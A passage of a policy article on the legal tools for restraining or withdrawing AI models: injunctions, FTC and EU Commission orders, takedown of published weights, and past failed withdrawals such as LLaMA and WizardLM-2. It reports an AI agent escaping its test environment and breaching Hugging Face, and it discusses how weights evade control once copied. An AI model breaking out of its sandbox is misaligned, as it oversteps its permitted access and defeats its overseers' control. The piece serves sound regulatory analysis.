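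This defence is less convincing if a company repeats a test after an agent has escaped. But carelessness is still different from intent, so criminal law is poorly suited to accidents, however serious. It also punishes past conduct and doesn't give prosecutors a general power to shut a model down.

The owner of an affected computer can also sue for damages and an injunction under both the federal statute and California's computer crime law. A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the Hugging Face breach violated the California law. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The nonprofit may first have to show that it is entitled to sue, since the California law gives that right to owners and lessees of the affected computers or data.

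To get an injunction, a plaintiff must usually show that the harm is likely to happen again. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the Supreme Court refused to let a man who had been choked by police seek an injunction against chokeholds, because he could not show a real and immediate threat that police would choke him again. OpenAI could similarly argue that a repeat is unlikely because it has since repaired its test environment. A judge who still saw a danger would probably order stronger isolation before considering a ban on using the model.

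In an emergency, a court can issue a temporary order within days, much faster than the Commission is likely to finish an investigation. But someone has to bring the case, and outsiders may not learn of a dangerous internal model until it has caused harm.

The Federal Trade Commission could also ask a court for an injunction, but only against conduct that breaks a law it enforces, such as the ban on unfair business practices. It would have to explain how a test that no consumer took part in was likely to injure consumers. On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny cites.

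### What withdrawal can do after publication

Publishing a model's weights counts as placing it on the EU market. The Commission's examples include offering a model through a public repository, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. Open-source developers are exempt from some paperwork unless their model has systemic risk. The Commission can therefore ask the developer of such a model to withdraw it.

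| Who receives the order | What the order could stop | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The official download and any hosted version | Copies that others have saved |
| Download sites | Public copies on those sites | Copies on foreign sites and file-sharing networks |
| Cloud companies | Paid access to the model | Copies on private computers |
| Businesses | Products built on the model | Private and foreign use |

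Each order would need its own legal basis, because the Commission's power over models covers only their providers.

Download sites can find exact copies by comparing digital fingerprints, short codes calculated from a file's contents. But changing even one weight or converting the file to a smaller format changes the fingerprint. To find altered copies, a site would need to test the model or rely on reports from users.

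Orders to cloud companies matter most for very large models. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Next Web. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, more than 17 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold. Most people would have to rent computers to run the model at a useful speed, so pressure on cloud companies could cut off many users. Such pressure would be less effective against a criminal group or foreign government with its own hardware, or against smaller models trained on Kimi K3's answers.

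### Three attempts to pull models back

Companies have tried several times to withdraw models, with little effect on existing copies. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers. Within about a week, someone leaked the weights through BitTorrent, which lets users share files directly with one another. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, but the weights kept circulating and programmers soon adapted the model to run on laptops.

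In April 2024 a Microsoft research team published WizardLM-2 and soon removed it, explaining that it had forgotten to run a required test for toxic output. Users had already saved the weights and posted new copies. The licence allowed redistribution, and commercial hosts kept offering the model.

In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported finding child sexual abuse images in the dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. They recommended that sites stop distributing models based on version 1.5 that lacked safety measures. The official copy stayed on Hugging Face until August 2024, when the company Runway deleted it without a public explanation. Users uploaded a replacement to the same site.

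These cases show how quickly copies spread, but they are weaker evidence of what a government could achieve. None of the companies could threaten users with fines, and no legal order required Hugging Face to remove the replacement copy of Stable Diffusion. A government could probably have kept the model off major sites and out of commercial products. Apparently, no government had ordered the withdrawal of a frontier model's published weights by early December 2026.

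### Developers who modify an open model

Someone who changes an open model can make it more dangerous without taking on the original developer's duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, whoever modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Even then, the duties cover only the modification, as Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes.

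If the original training took 6 × 10^25 operations, the limit would be 2 × 10^25. A programmer who removed the model's safeguards with 10^22 operations would use about 0.02% of the original amount. The programmer would not become a provider, so the Commission could not use its powers over providers to ask them to withdraw the modified model.

The Commission set a high limit so that ordinary businesses could adapt models without heavy paperwork, which is reasonable for a company teaching a model its product catalogue. But computing power is a poor measure of how much a modification changes the danger. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports cases in which institutions quickly changed an open model's abilities with fairly small datasets and far less than a third of the original computing power.

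Authorities have more options if someone turns a modified model into a product, since EU product safety law and China's filing rules can then apply. Neither covers someone who runs the modified weights at home.

### One model at three stages

Suppose a company in California trains a model that is very good at hacking. Only the company's employees use the model from January to March. The company releases it through a chatbot and an API in April, and publishes the weights in September.

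In February, the US Commerce Department could send an "is informed" letter to stop foreign employees from using the model. If the model had already broken into another company's network, a court could order the developer to isolate it better. If staff in Dublin used the model, the European Commission could try to request safeguards. An order blocking release could keep the model from the public, but American employees could still use it.

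From April to August, the company could obey almost any order within hours. The European Commission could request that it withdraw the model from the EU, a national regulator could block the chatbot locally, and an export control order could lead the company to shut the model down worldwide. The company would still have the weights, so it could keep using the model internally unless an order covered that too.

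An order in late August could still keep the weights private, if an authority had the power to forbid publication and the company obeyed. By October, orders could close the company's chatbot, remove the official download, and stop cloud companies and businesses from offering the model, but they could not reliably remove copies from private computers or from servers in countries that refused to cooperate.
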